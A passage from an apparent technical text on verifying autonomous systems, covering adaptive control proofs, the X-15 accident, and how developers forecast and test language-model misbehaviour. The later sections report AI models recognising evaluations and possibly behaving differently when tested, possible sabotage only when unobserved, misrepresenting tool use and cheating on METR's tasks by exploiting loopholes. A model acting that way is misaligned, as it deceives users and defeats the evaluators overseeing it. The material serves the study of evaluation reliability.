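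Suppose that x is a taxi's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, and that steering removes half of this distance at each step. The next position is x + u, with u = −0.5x. A taxi that starts within 1 metre of the centre will be within a millimetre of it after ten steps. But a careless calculation would add the range of x, −1 to 1, to the range of u, −0.5 to 0.5, and get −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the calculated range would extend more than 57 metres to each side. As in the two-neuron network, this calculation ignores the connection between two quantities that depend on the same x. Reachability tools therefore use shapes that preserve such connections, though these require more computation.

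Checking one step can sometimes prove that a system will stay within limits forever. If wind pushes the taxi up to 0.1 metres either way at each step, a taxi that starts within 0.2 metres of the centre will next be within 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 metres, so it can never leave that band. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 12 queries about similar guarantees, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Two tools also settled all 80 queries about the stability of a neural controller for a simple model of a quadrotor drone. However, the model of the drone's motion was a neural network trained to approximate the real equations. An error in the model of a physical system can make such a proof irrelevant, just as assuming too much braking power can make a simulated stop look safe.

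### A controller that learns and stays stable

All of these controllers are fixed. For some controllers that learn online, engineers can still prove stability, even though the controller will change in ways that nobody can calculate in advance. Let x be a deviation that should be zero, such as an error in an aircraft's pitch, and let x' be its rate of change. Suppose that

x' = ax + u

where a is a constant that the designer doesn't know. If a is positive, the deviation grows by itself. The controller pushes back with u = −kx, and increases its gain k for as long as there is a deviation:

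k' = γx²

The positive constant γ sets the speed of learning. Substituting for u gives x' = (a − k)x, so the deviation shrinks once k exceeds a.

To prove that x goes to zero, the designer looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that resembles energy in that it is never negative and never increases. Let K be any number greater than a. It appears only in the proof, so the designer doesn't need to know its value. Define

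V = x²/2 + (k − K)²/(2γ)

The rate of change of V is

V' = xx' + (k − K)k'/γ = (a − k)x² + (k − K)x² = −(K − a)x²

The learning rule is chosen so that the terms containing k cancel. Since K is greater than a, V never increases, so x and k both stay bounded. The total fall in V equals (K − a) times the integral of x² over time, and it can't exceed V's starting value, so the integral is finite. Because x' is also bounded, x can't change arbitrarily fast. If x kept returning to some fixed distance from zero, each return would therefore add at least a fixed amount to the integral, which would then be infinite. So x must go to zero, whatever the value of a.

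This is a strong result, but it doesn't limit how far x strays on the way. For this plant, γx² + (k − a)² stays constant, so the path can be calculated exactly. If γ = 1 and the system starts at x = 1 and k = 0, the deviation peaks at about 1.4 when a = 1 and at about 10 when a = 10. An aircraft that breaks up at a deviation of 5 would be lost in the second case, even though its controller is provably stable.

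### The X-15 and unmodelled dynamics

On 15 November 1967, the pilot Michael Adams died when his X-15 rocket plane broke up over California. The aircraft had an adaptive flight controller, Honeywell's MH-96, which raised its gains until it detected a small oscillation and then lowered them slightly. After an electrical disturbance during the climb, the aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin, but by NASA's account the controller then began a sustained oscillation, which prevented it from lowering the pitch gain. As the aircraft dived into thicker air, the same movements of its control surfaces produced much larger forces, which tore it apart.

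Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reanalysed the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). The MH-96 had entered use without a Lyapunov stability proof. In their simulations, an X-15 with a model of the MH-96 became unstable after a control-surface failure, while a newer adaptive controller, designed with Lyapunov methods, kept the aircraft stable. This suggests that the controller's design mattered, although a simulation can't establish that Adams would have survived with the newer one. The electrical fault and his apparent misreading of an instrument also contributed to the accident.

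By about 1980, researchers had proved that a broad class of adaptive controllers was stable. In work published between 1982 and 1985, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed that these guarantees could fail in ordinary conditions. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the form of the plant's equations and lacked only the values of the constants. Real plants also have fast dynamics that the equations leave out, such as actuator delays, and are subject to small disturbances. Together, these could make a controller's gain drift upwards until the system became unstable.

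The learning controller above can show the same effect. Let a and γ both equal 1, and suppose that commands pass through two actuator stages, each with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. A standard stability test shows that the loop is then stable only while k is between 1 and 16.2. Now add a constant push of size 1, such as a steady wind. The deviation settles near 1/(k − 1) instead of zero, so k keeps rising. For about twenty minutes the deviation shrinks, eventually to about 0.07, and an engineer who judged the controller by its record would grow more confident in it. Then k passes 16.2, and the system begins to oscillate with growing amplitude.

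Control engineers answered with several modifications to the learning rule. A dead zone stops the learning when the deviation is small. In the example, a dead zone of 0.1 would stop k at about 11, well within the stable range. Another method, called projection, stops k at a fixed maximum. A third, σ-modification, adds a leak that pulls k back towards zero:

k' = γx² − σk

Each of these makes the guarantee weaker or requires more knowledge. With the dead zone, x ends up near 0.1 instead of zero, and the designer needs to know roughly how large the disturbances are. Projection requires a maximum for k that is above a but low enough for the neglected dynamics. If the leak is too strong, k may settle below the value needed to control the plant. A controller that works in practice needs bounds on the uncertainty in the plant and its disturbances, although the original proof seemed to require almost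 no knowledge of the plant.

### The specification gap

Even a correct proof with a good plant model may concern the wrong property. The usual specification for an image classifier takes one correctly labelled photograph and requires the same label for every image in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. If a tool proves this for a photograph of a pedestrian, the proof doesn't cover the next video frame, because the pedestrian has moved slightly and the pixels along their outline have changed by far more than the permitted amount. Robustness also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a detector that labels a person carrying plywood as "sign" may provably do the same for every similar image.

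Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements concern objects, their positions and how they move over time, not pixels. A proof about a model is useful only when engineers can connect it to those requirements. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) had already called the lack of unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) still gives "avoid collisions with pedestrians" as an example of a property that is difficult even to define.

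Some benchmarks in the 2026 competition are meant to represent changes in the world instead of changes in pixels. One covers every view that a camera would record if it moved slightly. The tools settled 99 of its 100 queries, but the permitted movement is about ten micrometres, which a taxi at 50 kilometres an hour travels in less than a millionth of a second.

Another benchmark uses a generative network that produces road images from a chosen distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers describing the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The specification requires the estimate to be close to the chosen distance. This requirement matches what a driver needs much better. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 queries, 12 of them by finding a counterexample. But a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

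Proofs about language classifiers have a similar gap. One set of 1,080 queries concerns two small classifiers, one of which recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which defines a point in space. The benchmark's designers paraphrased a sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting points, and the tools had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The tools found counterexamples for 662 of the boxes. But a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the far larger language model that produces the numbers.

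A more modest approach is to prove a conditional claim. For the taxi, engineers could prove that if the detector reports every pedestrian within 0.3 seconds and the brakes work as specified, the taxi stops in time. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing down such assumptions and guarantees for each component, and requiring the detector to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail so that, for example, a fallback controller can take over. Engineers can then prove the planner's part, but they still rely on testing for the claim about the detector. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, accepts the same limitation for household robots, whose behaviour people can assess "under the assumptions of their models".

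### What engineers have proved about working systems

Farrell and colleagues compare 11 case studies of autonomous systems, which specialists discussed at a workshop in 2024. Six of the case studies show how the methods fit together in practice.

| System | What engineers proved or checked | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm that grasps space debris | Proofs about the software against formal requirements, plus runtime monitors and physical tests | Whether results from simulation hold on hardware |
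| Underwater vehicle that inspects pipes | Properties of the neural networks that interpret sonar, and parts of the closed loop | Uncertain currents and limited sensing |
| Household assistant robot | Properties of the rules that choose its actions | Changing homes and different kinds of users |
| Robot that hands table legs to a person | Formal checks of the handover, compared with simulation and experiments | Tasks beyond this narrow one |
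| Fire-fighting drone | Properties of the software, platform and mission, plus tests generated from a model | Reliability of its perception |
| Nuclear inspection robot | Model checking of its program, plus runtime monitoring | What evidence would be acceptable in a nuclear plant |

The proofs mostly cover written software and decision rules, but most of the open problems involve sensing, hardware and the systems' surroundings. Machine learning was not central to eight of the 11 systems, and only the underwater vehicle's entry lists neural-network verification as a method. The case studies are therefore better evidence that formal methods work on robots than that they work on learned components.

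The debris-removal project shows why physical tests remain necessary. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements on matters such as the choice of grasping point and the force applied, and their monitors detected deliberately introduced faults. But some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation proved inadequate on the physical equipment. Researchers on the handover project planned for such disagreements. They used formal verification, simulation and experiments with people to check whether the robot released a table leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip were all correct. When one method gave an unexpected result, they used it to correct the models or requirements in the others.

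## Predicting a language model's behaviour before release

Developers can't yet prove much about a large language model as a whole, so they have to predict its behaviour from samples. Every model will sometimes invent a fact or help with a request it should refuse. Before release, developers want to know how often this will happen once millions of people use the model.

### Why fixed test sets say little about rates in use

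Developers usually predict a model's behaviour by testing it on fixed sets of prompts, the messages that a model receives. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, come from past conversations in which a model misbehaved. Such tests can show that a model fails, but they are poor evidence of how often it will fail in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares failure rates on Challenging Prompts with those in ordinary use for several of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 produced disallowed sexual content for 3.9% of the Challenging Prompts on that subject, but in only about 0.09% of its responses to ordinary users.

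This gap matters more because the two figures don't always rise and fall together. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the failure rate on prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in ordinary use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 responses. Prompts that developers select because an earlier model failed on them don't represent what people usually ask.

A fixed set of prompts also covers only the kinds of misbehaviour somebody thought to include, and only some of the ways to provoke them. None of the four models failed any of the Challenging Prompts on extremism, but in ordinary use the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

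Scale would be a problem even if the prompts were perfectly representative. By the 3/b rule, 1,000 prompts without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%. A service that produces 10 million responses a day could stay below that rate and still fail almost 30,000 times a day.

Finally, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, since its training data includes a lot of text about how people test language models. This is less of a problem with a driverless taxi, because being on a test track rather than a street doesn't usually change how it brakes.

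### Deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to avoid most of these problems by reusing real conversations. Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to help plan a trip to Japan and then asked how much 340 euros is in yen. Their program deletes GPT-5.2's answer to that question and everything after it, then has the unreleased GPT-5.4 answer instead. It does this for a large random sample of recent conversations, after removing information that identifies the users.

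An automated audit then searches the new answers for previously unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers add any important new kind to their list and fix a grading procedure for each item. In this study, the procedure was a set of instructions to another language model, GPT-5 Thinking. The forecast for each item is the share of answers that its grader flags. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

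The old conversations are a sample from the disturbance model, to use the term from the simulated taxi trips, so nobody has to write that model down or guess how often people ask about exchange rates. The method is plain sampling, and its forecast is accurate only to the extent that future conversations resemble past ones.

The program replaces only one answer because the user's later messages were reactions to the old one. Recorded taxi trips have the same limitation, since if the new software brakes earlier than the old software, the recording no longer shows how the driver behind would react. Simulating several turns would also require a model of the user, and it didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

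The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some involved disallowed content, such as harassment, and others involved misleading the user, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the misbehaviour rates may not apply to them.

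### How good the forecasts were

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of change right. In the categories both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

The difference is less impressive than it looks from the percentages. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were the extremism cases, where it predicted no change because both models scored zero. Without those cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7. If smaller changes count too, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

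Deployment simulation also predicts the rate itself, and most of its forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real figure. But a developer can make a forecast without any simulation by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in only 11 of 20 categories. These are six of them, with rates per 100,000 responses:

| Category | GPT-5.4 in use | Simulation forecast | Previous model's rate |
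|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and statistical tests before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, which they say they did before looking at any outcomes. They later found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, even though both corrections made their own method look worse. The table gives the p-value at each stage, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable to simulation if simulation had no real advantage.

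| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

There is some evidence that deployment simulation predicts a model's behaviour better than Challenging Prompts, though Williams and colleagues say the corrected result shouldn't count as confirmation. There is no evidence that it predicts better overall than using the previous model's rate. The only forecasts made before the release weren't clearly better than either alternative.

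Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes the old rate hard to beat as a prediction. Simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is a reasonable defence of simulation, since a developer mostly needs warning of large changes. But the developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much, so it can't use simulation for those and the old rate for the rest.

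OpenAI also tested its own models with its own graders on conversations that outsiders can't see. The registered plan and the published corrections make the results more credible, but they don't replace independent replication. Williams and colleagues took a step towards that by running the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. An outside auditor could therefore get a rough forecast, at least for ordinary chat.

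### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking is the largest error in the table. The model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. In the example of the trip to Japan, it might type 340 multiplied by a remembered exchange rate into the tool and present the answer as if it had looked it up. The answer could be right, but the user would be wrong about where it came from.

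The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later audited a simulated release of that model and found the problem, so the method could have given a warning before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew existed. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a closer estimate of 11.0, about a third of the real rate.

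To find out where such errors came from, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. This gave them three rates to compare:

- A: GPT-5.4 answering in the simulator, on old GPT-5.2 conversations (the forecast)
- B: GPT-5.4 answering in the simulator, on GPT-5.4 conversations
- C: GPT-5.4 answering real users

A and B differ only in the source of the conversations. B and C have the same kind of conversations but different surroundings, including the software that runs the model and the tools it can use. Since A/C = (A/B) × (B/C), the forecast's total error is the product of the errors from these two differences. If one error doubles the forecast and the other halves it, they cancel and the forecast looks perfect.

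Flaws in the simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulator must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking forecast's error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate answers and the software that serves ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it.

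The real rates also change even when the model stays the same. They typically varied more during one model's period of use than they changed from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts the standing instructions it gives its models. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, which should reduce the error from changing traffic but leaves a smaller sample.

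Tools are harder to simulate when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task by running commands and editing files. Real tools might let an untested model delete something important, but simulated ones might return unrealistic results. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a second language model simulate the tools. This second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past tool results and read-only versions of online services.

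They then showed another model, the judge, pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of these aids, and 49.5% when it used all of them, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might still notice differences.

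### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such failures from much smaller tests by getting more information from each prompt.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, p. A test that samples each prompt once will usually record a prompt with p = 0.001 as safe, just like a prompt with p = 0, whereas measuring p distinguishes the two.

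Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. It roughly estimates the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. With 1,000 test prompts, the highest elicitation probability estimates Q(1,000) and the tenth highest estimates Q(100). The developer wants to know Q(n) for a much larger n.

Jones and colleagues first convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p but has no upper or lower limit. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the largest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the logarithm of the chance of exceeding a score t is a straight line:

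log P(ψ > t) = at + b

where a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Let ψₙ be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. The probability on the left is then 1/n, so

−log n = aψₙ + b, and therefore ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints log n − b in this last step, which appears to be a slip. It would change the constant in the result but not the exponent. Converting the score back into a probability gives

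−log Q(n) = e^(−ψₙ) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

With C = e^(b/a) and c = −1/a, which is positive, this becomes the power law −log Q(n) = C·n^(−c). Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

Suppose that tests give Q(100) = 0.001 and Q(1,000) = 0.01. The natural logarithms are −6.91 and −4.61, so the factor is two thirds.

| Number of prompts, n | −log Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
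|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 | measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 | forecast |

In the test, the worst prompt produced a harmful answer only about once in a hundred attempts. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about one harmful answer in eight attempts.

The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If Q(1,000) were 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall to 0.04, and if it were 0.02, the forecast would rise to 0.29. Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest scores instead of two, which reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

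Many prompts can together pose a high risk even if the worst of them is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 people each send one prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 50,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%. Jones and colleagues calculate this total risk by sampling elicitation probabilities from the measured values and the fitted tail.

### How well the extrapolation worked

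Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 prompts. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They then compared the forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the simpler method. Many of the probabilities were tiny, though, and an error of that size matters little if the true value is one in a billion. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This difference is important because an underestimate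 makes a model look safer than it is.

In most of these tests, "harmful answer" meant one exact sentence. Measuring p then takes little compute, because the model already calculates a probability for every word it might write next, but a real user could get the same information in many different words. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts 75% of the time. They were also better on average than the simpler method at predicting whether a model would choose actions such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions.

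A power law of this form also implies that Q(n) approaches 1 as n grows, so that with enough prompts, someone will find one that works almost every time. If training or a filter caps p below 1, the forecast will eventually be too high. In a related experiment on automated attacks, Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and that the excess grew as they extrapolated further.

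The largest deployment in the experiments was a thousand times the size of the test, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would mean running billions of prompts. The researchers also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when one fails, and people find new uses for a model after its release. The method therefore helps with scale but not with a change in what people ask. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and tested their own company's models, as OpenAI's researchers did.

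### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers have three main ways to measure whether a model recognises a test. They can show it a conversation and ask whether it came from a test, search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or look for a difference in its internal activity.

Williams and colleagues used the first two on GPT-5.2. When asked directly, the model classified at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`. In tests of the model's alignment, such as whether it would deceive its overseers, its reasoning mentioned being in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The rates for simulated deployments were all within a factor of 2.6 of those for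 real conversations.

That result strongly supports reusing real conversations, but the test was easier than an actual forecast because GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had started itself. Before a release, the new model has to continue an older model's conversations.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that this difference can matter. When they asked models to tell tests from real use, the answers depended partly on which model had written the conversation. All the judging models tended to rate conversations with Claude models as more like real use, and replacing up to nine of the most recent messages didn't remove the effect. The effect may be smaller between two versions of GPT-5 than between models from different companies, but Williams and colleagues didn't measure it.

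Li and colleagues scored 12 models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well a model would recognise tests without being asked, provided that it answers honestly.

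More realistic simulation removes only some of the clues that a model is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a realistic imitation of a coding assistant's working environment. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that models could hardly distinguish it from real use when the tasks were ordinary. Shown one conversation of each kind, the best model picked out the test 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But models still recognised tests that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, because the task itself was suspicious.

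Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. When one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could reason before answering, it mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases. The researchers warn that a model inclined to sabotage might do so only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. This problem is hard to solve by making tests more realistic, because developers can't easily find ordinary conversations that contain a rare, high-stakes opportunity for sabotage.

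Counting how often a model mentions being tested also misses cases where it recognises a test but doesn't say so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six models whose weights are public. Using the most informative layer of each model, they could distinguish test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of this awareness, and the internal signal was almost useless for predicting which answers would show it.

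However, test prompts often look different from ordinary ones, so a model may be reacting to the format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, checked this in 32 runs with open models, using real requests written in the style of a benchmark and tests written in a casual style. The best AUROC on these prompts was only 0.622, and some models that had seemed good at recognising tests did no better than chance.

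### Does awareness change behaviour?

If a model recognises a test, the results are distorted only if it then behaves differently. The evidence on whether models do this is mixed, partly because researchers have studied different things.

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open models the same prompts in six languages, with and without telling them outright that they were in a safety test. The announcement raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9. Telling the models instead that their answers were logged to improve the service changed refusals of harmful requests by only 2.5 points.

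An effect of that size could badly distort a safety test. If a model wrongly helped with 20% of harmful requests in ordinary use, it would help with only about 6% in the test.

However, Garg and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, which found that awareness expressed in a model's output had little effect on its behaviour. In a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, which they also cite, only five of 25 models complied with requests noticeably more often in one setting than in the other. These findings don't necessarily contradict the 13.8 points. An announcement at the top of a prompt is a kind of instruction, and a model may become cautious because the text mentions safety, even if inferring on its own that it was being tested would not have changed its behaviour.

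Nayan and colleagues provide some support for that explanation. Across 35 open models, telling a model that a grader would assess its answer reduced its compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 points on average, and telling it that the situation was real reduced it by 5.8 points. If models simply behaved better in tests, telling them the situation was real should have raised compliance. Most of the effects on individual models weren't statistically significant, but calling a situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points.

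They also compared several measures of awareness across models, including how well a model recognised tests and how much its behaviour changed. Only one of the 15 correlations between these measures was significant. A developer therefore can't use a recognition score to estimate how inaccurate its test results are.

It is fairly clear that wording can change how often a model refuses, but much less clear how much a model's unprompted suspicion changes it. Most experiments on behaviour used open models smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Garg and colleagues switched off reasoning where a model had it. Larger models that reason at length have more opportunity to notice a test and act on it. For now, the safest course is probably to measure awareness alongside every safety test, as Li and colleagues recommend, and to treat good results on easily recognised tests with caution.

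### When the model cheats

A model can also exploit a test, not just recognise it. METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, gives models more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It uses the results to calculate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't how long the model can run.

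In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or takes advantage of a loophole. R&D World gives the results under three different scoring rules:

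| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours (confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

Suppose, for example, a model attempts 16-hour tasks 20 times. It solves six honestly, fails four honestly and cheats on ten. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, so the time horizon is below 16 hours. If the cheating attempts are excluded, the rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%. Under either of the last two rules, the time horizon is above 16 hours, although the model's behaviour is the same.

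Discarding attempts in which a model cheated can bias the result. If the model cheats mostly when it can't solve a task, the remaining attempts contain too many successes. Transformer reports that discarding them would also have removed data from some of METR's most informative tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

The usual rule, which counts shortcuts as failures, gives a figure of 11.3 hours. This could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve those tasks without the shortcuts. Counting shortcuts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and produces a figure far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

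This is another case of the oracle problem, more serious than a few faulty tests in a programming benchmark, because the model passed the automatic check without doing the work. METR could identify many of these cases because OpenAI gave it access to the model's unedited reasoning. It might have missed others, which would have counted as successes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report before publication, so the report is not completely independent.

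The cheating may be the most useful finding for a developer. A time horizon is of little use for predicting how the model will behave when a customer asks it to fix a program and has only an automatic test to check the result. To estimate how often the model would cheat in this situation, the developer would need a sample of real programming jobs and a grader that can recognise a shortcut.

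## Finding and repairing the cause of a failure

Engineers usually debug ordinary software by reducing a failure to the smallest case that still fails, then looking for the code responsible. Programs can automate much of this work if the same input always gives the same result and the fault lies in an identifiable piece of code. Systems with learned components often meet neither condition.

### Delta debugging

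In July 1999, the Mozilla web browser project had more than 370 bug reports that nobody had reduced to a simple case. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated the job with an algorithm called delta debugging. It needs a failing input that a program can cut into parts, and a test that recognises the failure. The algorithm starts with two pieces and applies these rules:

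1. If one piece fails by itself, keep only that piece and cut it in two.
2. Otherwise, if the input still fails without one of the pieces, discard that piece.
3. Otherwise, cut the input into twice as many pieces, or stop if every piece is already a single part.

Suppose a simulated taxi trip contains eight unusual events and ends in a collision. Event 3 is glare on the camera, event 6 is a child stepping off the kerb, and the collision happens only if both occur.

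| Events in the simulation | Collision? | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, then 5–8 | no, no | cut into four pairs |
| each pair alone | no, four times | try leaving out one pair |
| 3–8 | yes | discard 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 7, 8 | no | keep 5 and 6 |
| 3–6 | yes | discard 7 and 8, then cut into single events |
| 3, 4, 5 and 6, each alone | no, four times | try leaving out one event |
| 4, 5, 6 | no | keep 3 |
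| 3, 5, 6 | yes | discard 4 |
| 3, 6 | yes | discard 5 and stop |

This takes 16 simulations if the program stores earlier results, whereas trying every combination would take 256. The result is what Zeller and Hildebrandt call 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single event prevents the collision. A smaller failing case may still exist, but reaching it would require removing several events at once. Some reduced inputs make no sense, such as one in which a passenger gets off a bus that the algorithm has deleted, so a test can return "unresolved" as well as pass or fail.

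Mozilla crashed after 95 user actions, including printing a web page with 896 lines of code. The algorithm reduced the actions to three and the page to one line. It needed 139 test runs, which took 35 minutes on a 500 MHz computer.

### Fault localisation

A short failing input doesn't show which line of the program is wrong. One way to narrow it down is to compare the lines that ran in failing tests with those that ran in passing tests. The Ochiai score, which software engineers borrowed from biology, ranks each line by

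F / √(T × (F + P))

where F and P are the numbers of failing and passing tests that ran the line, and T is the total number of failing tests. A line that ran in every failing test and in no passing test scores 1.

The four-line program below decides when a taxi should brake. On a wet road the taxi needs 1.2 times its dry braking distance, but the programmer divided by 1.2 instead of multiplying. Two tests on a dry road pass. On a wet road, the tests at 40 and 50 kilometres an hour fail, while a test at 10 passes because the 2-metre margin covers the error.

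| Line | Program | Failing tests that ran it | Passing tests that ran it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d = braking distance on a dry road | 2 | 3 | 0.63 |
| 2 | if the road is wet: | 2 | 3 | 0.63 |
| 3 | d = d / 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 4 | brake if the gap is at most d + 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.63 |

The score correctly ranks line 3 highest. However, it measures only correlation, so it can't distinguish between lines that always run together, and it gives no score to a line that the programmer forgot to write. Like code coverage, it is almost useless for a neural network, because every line runs in every test and so gets the same score.

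### What changes when behaviour is learned

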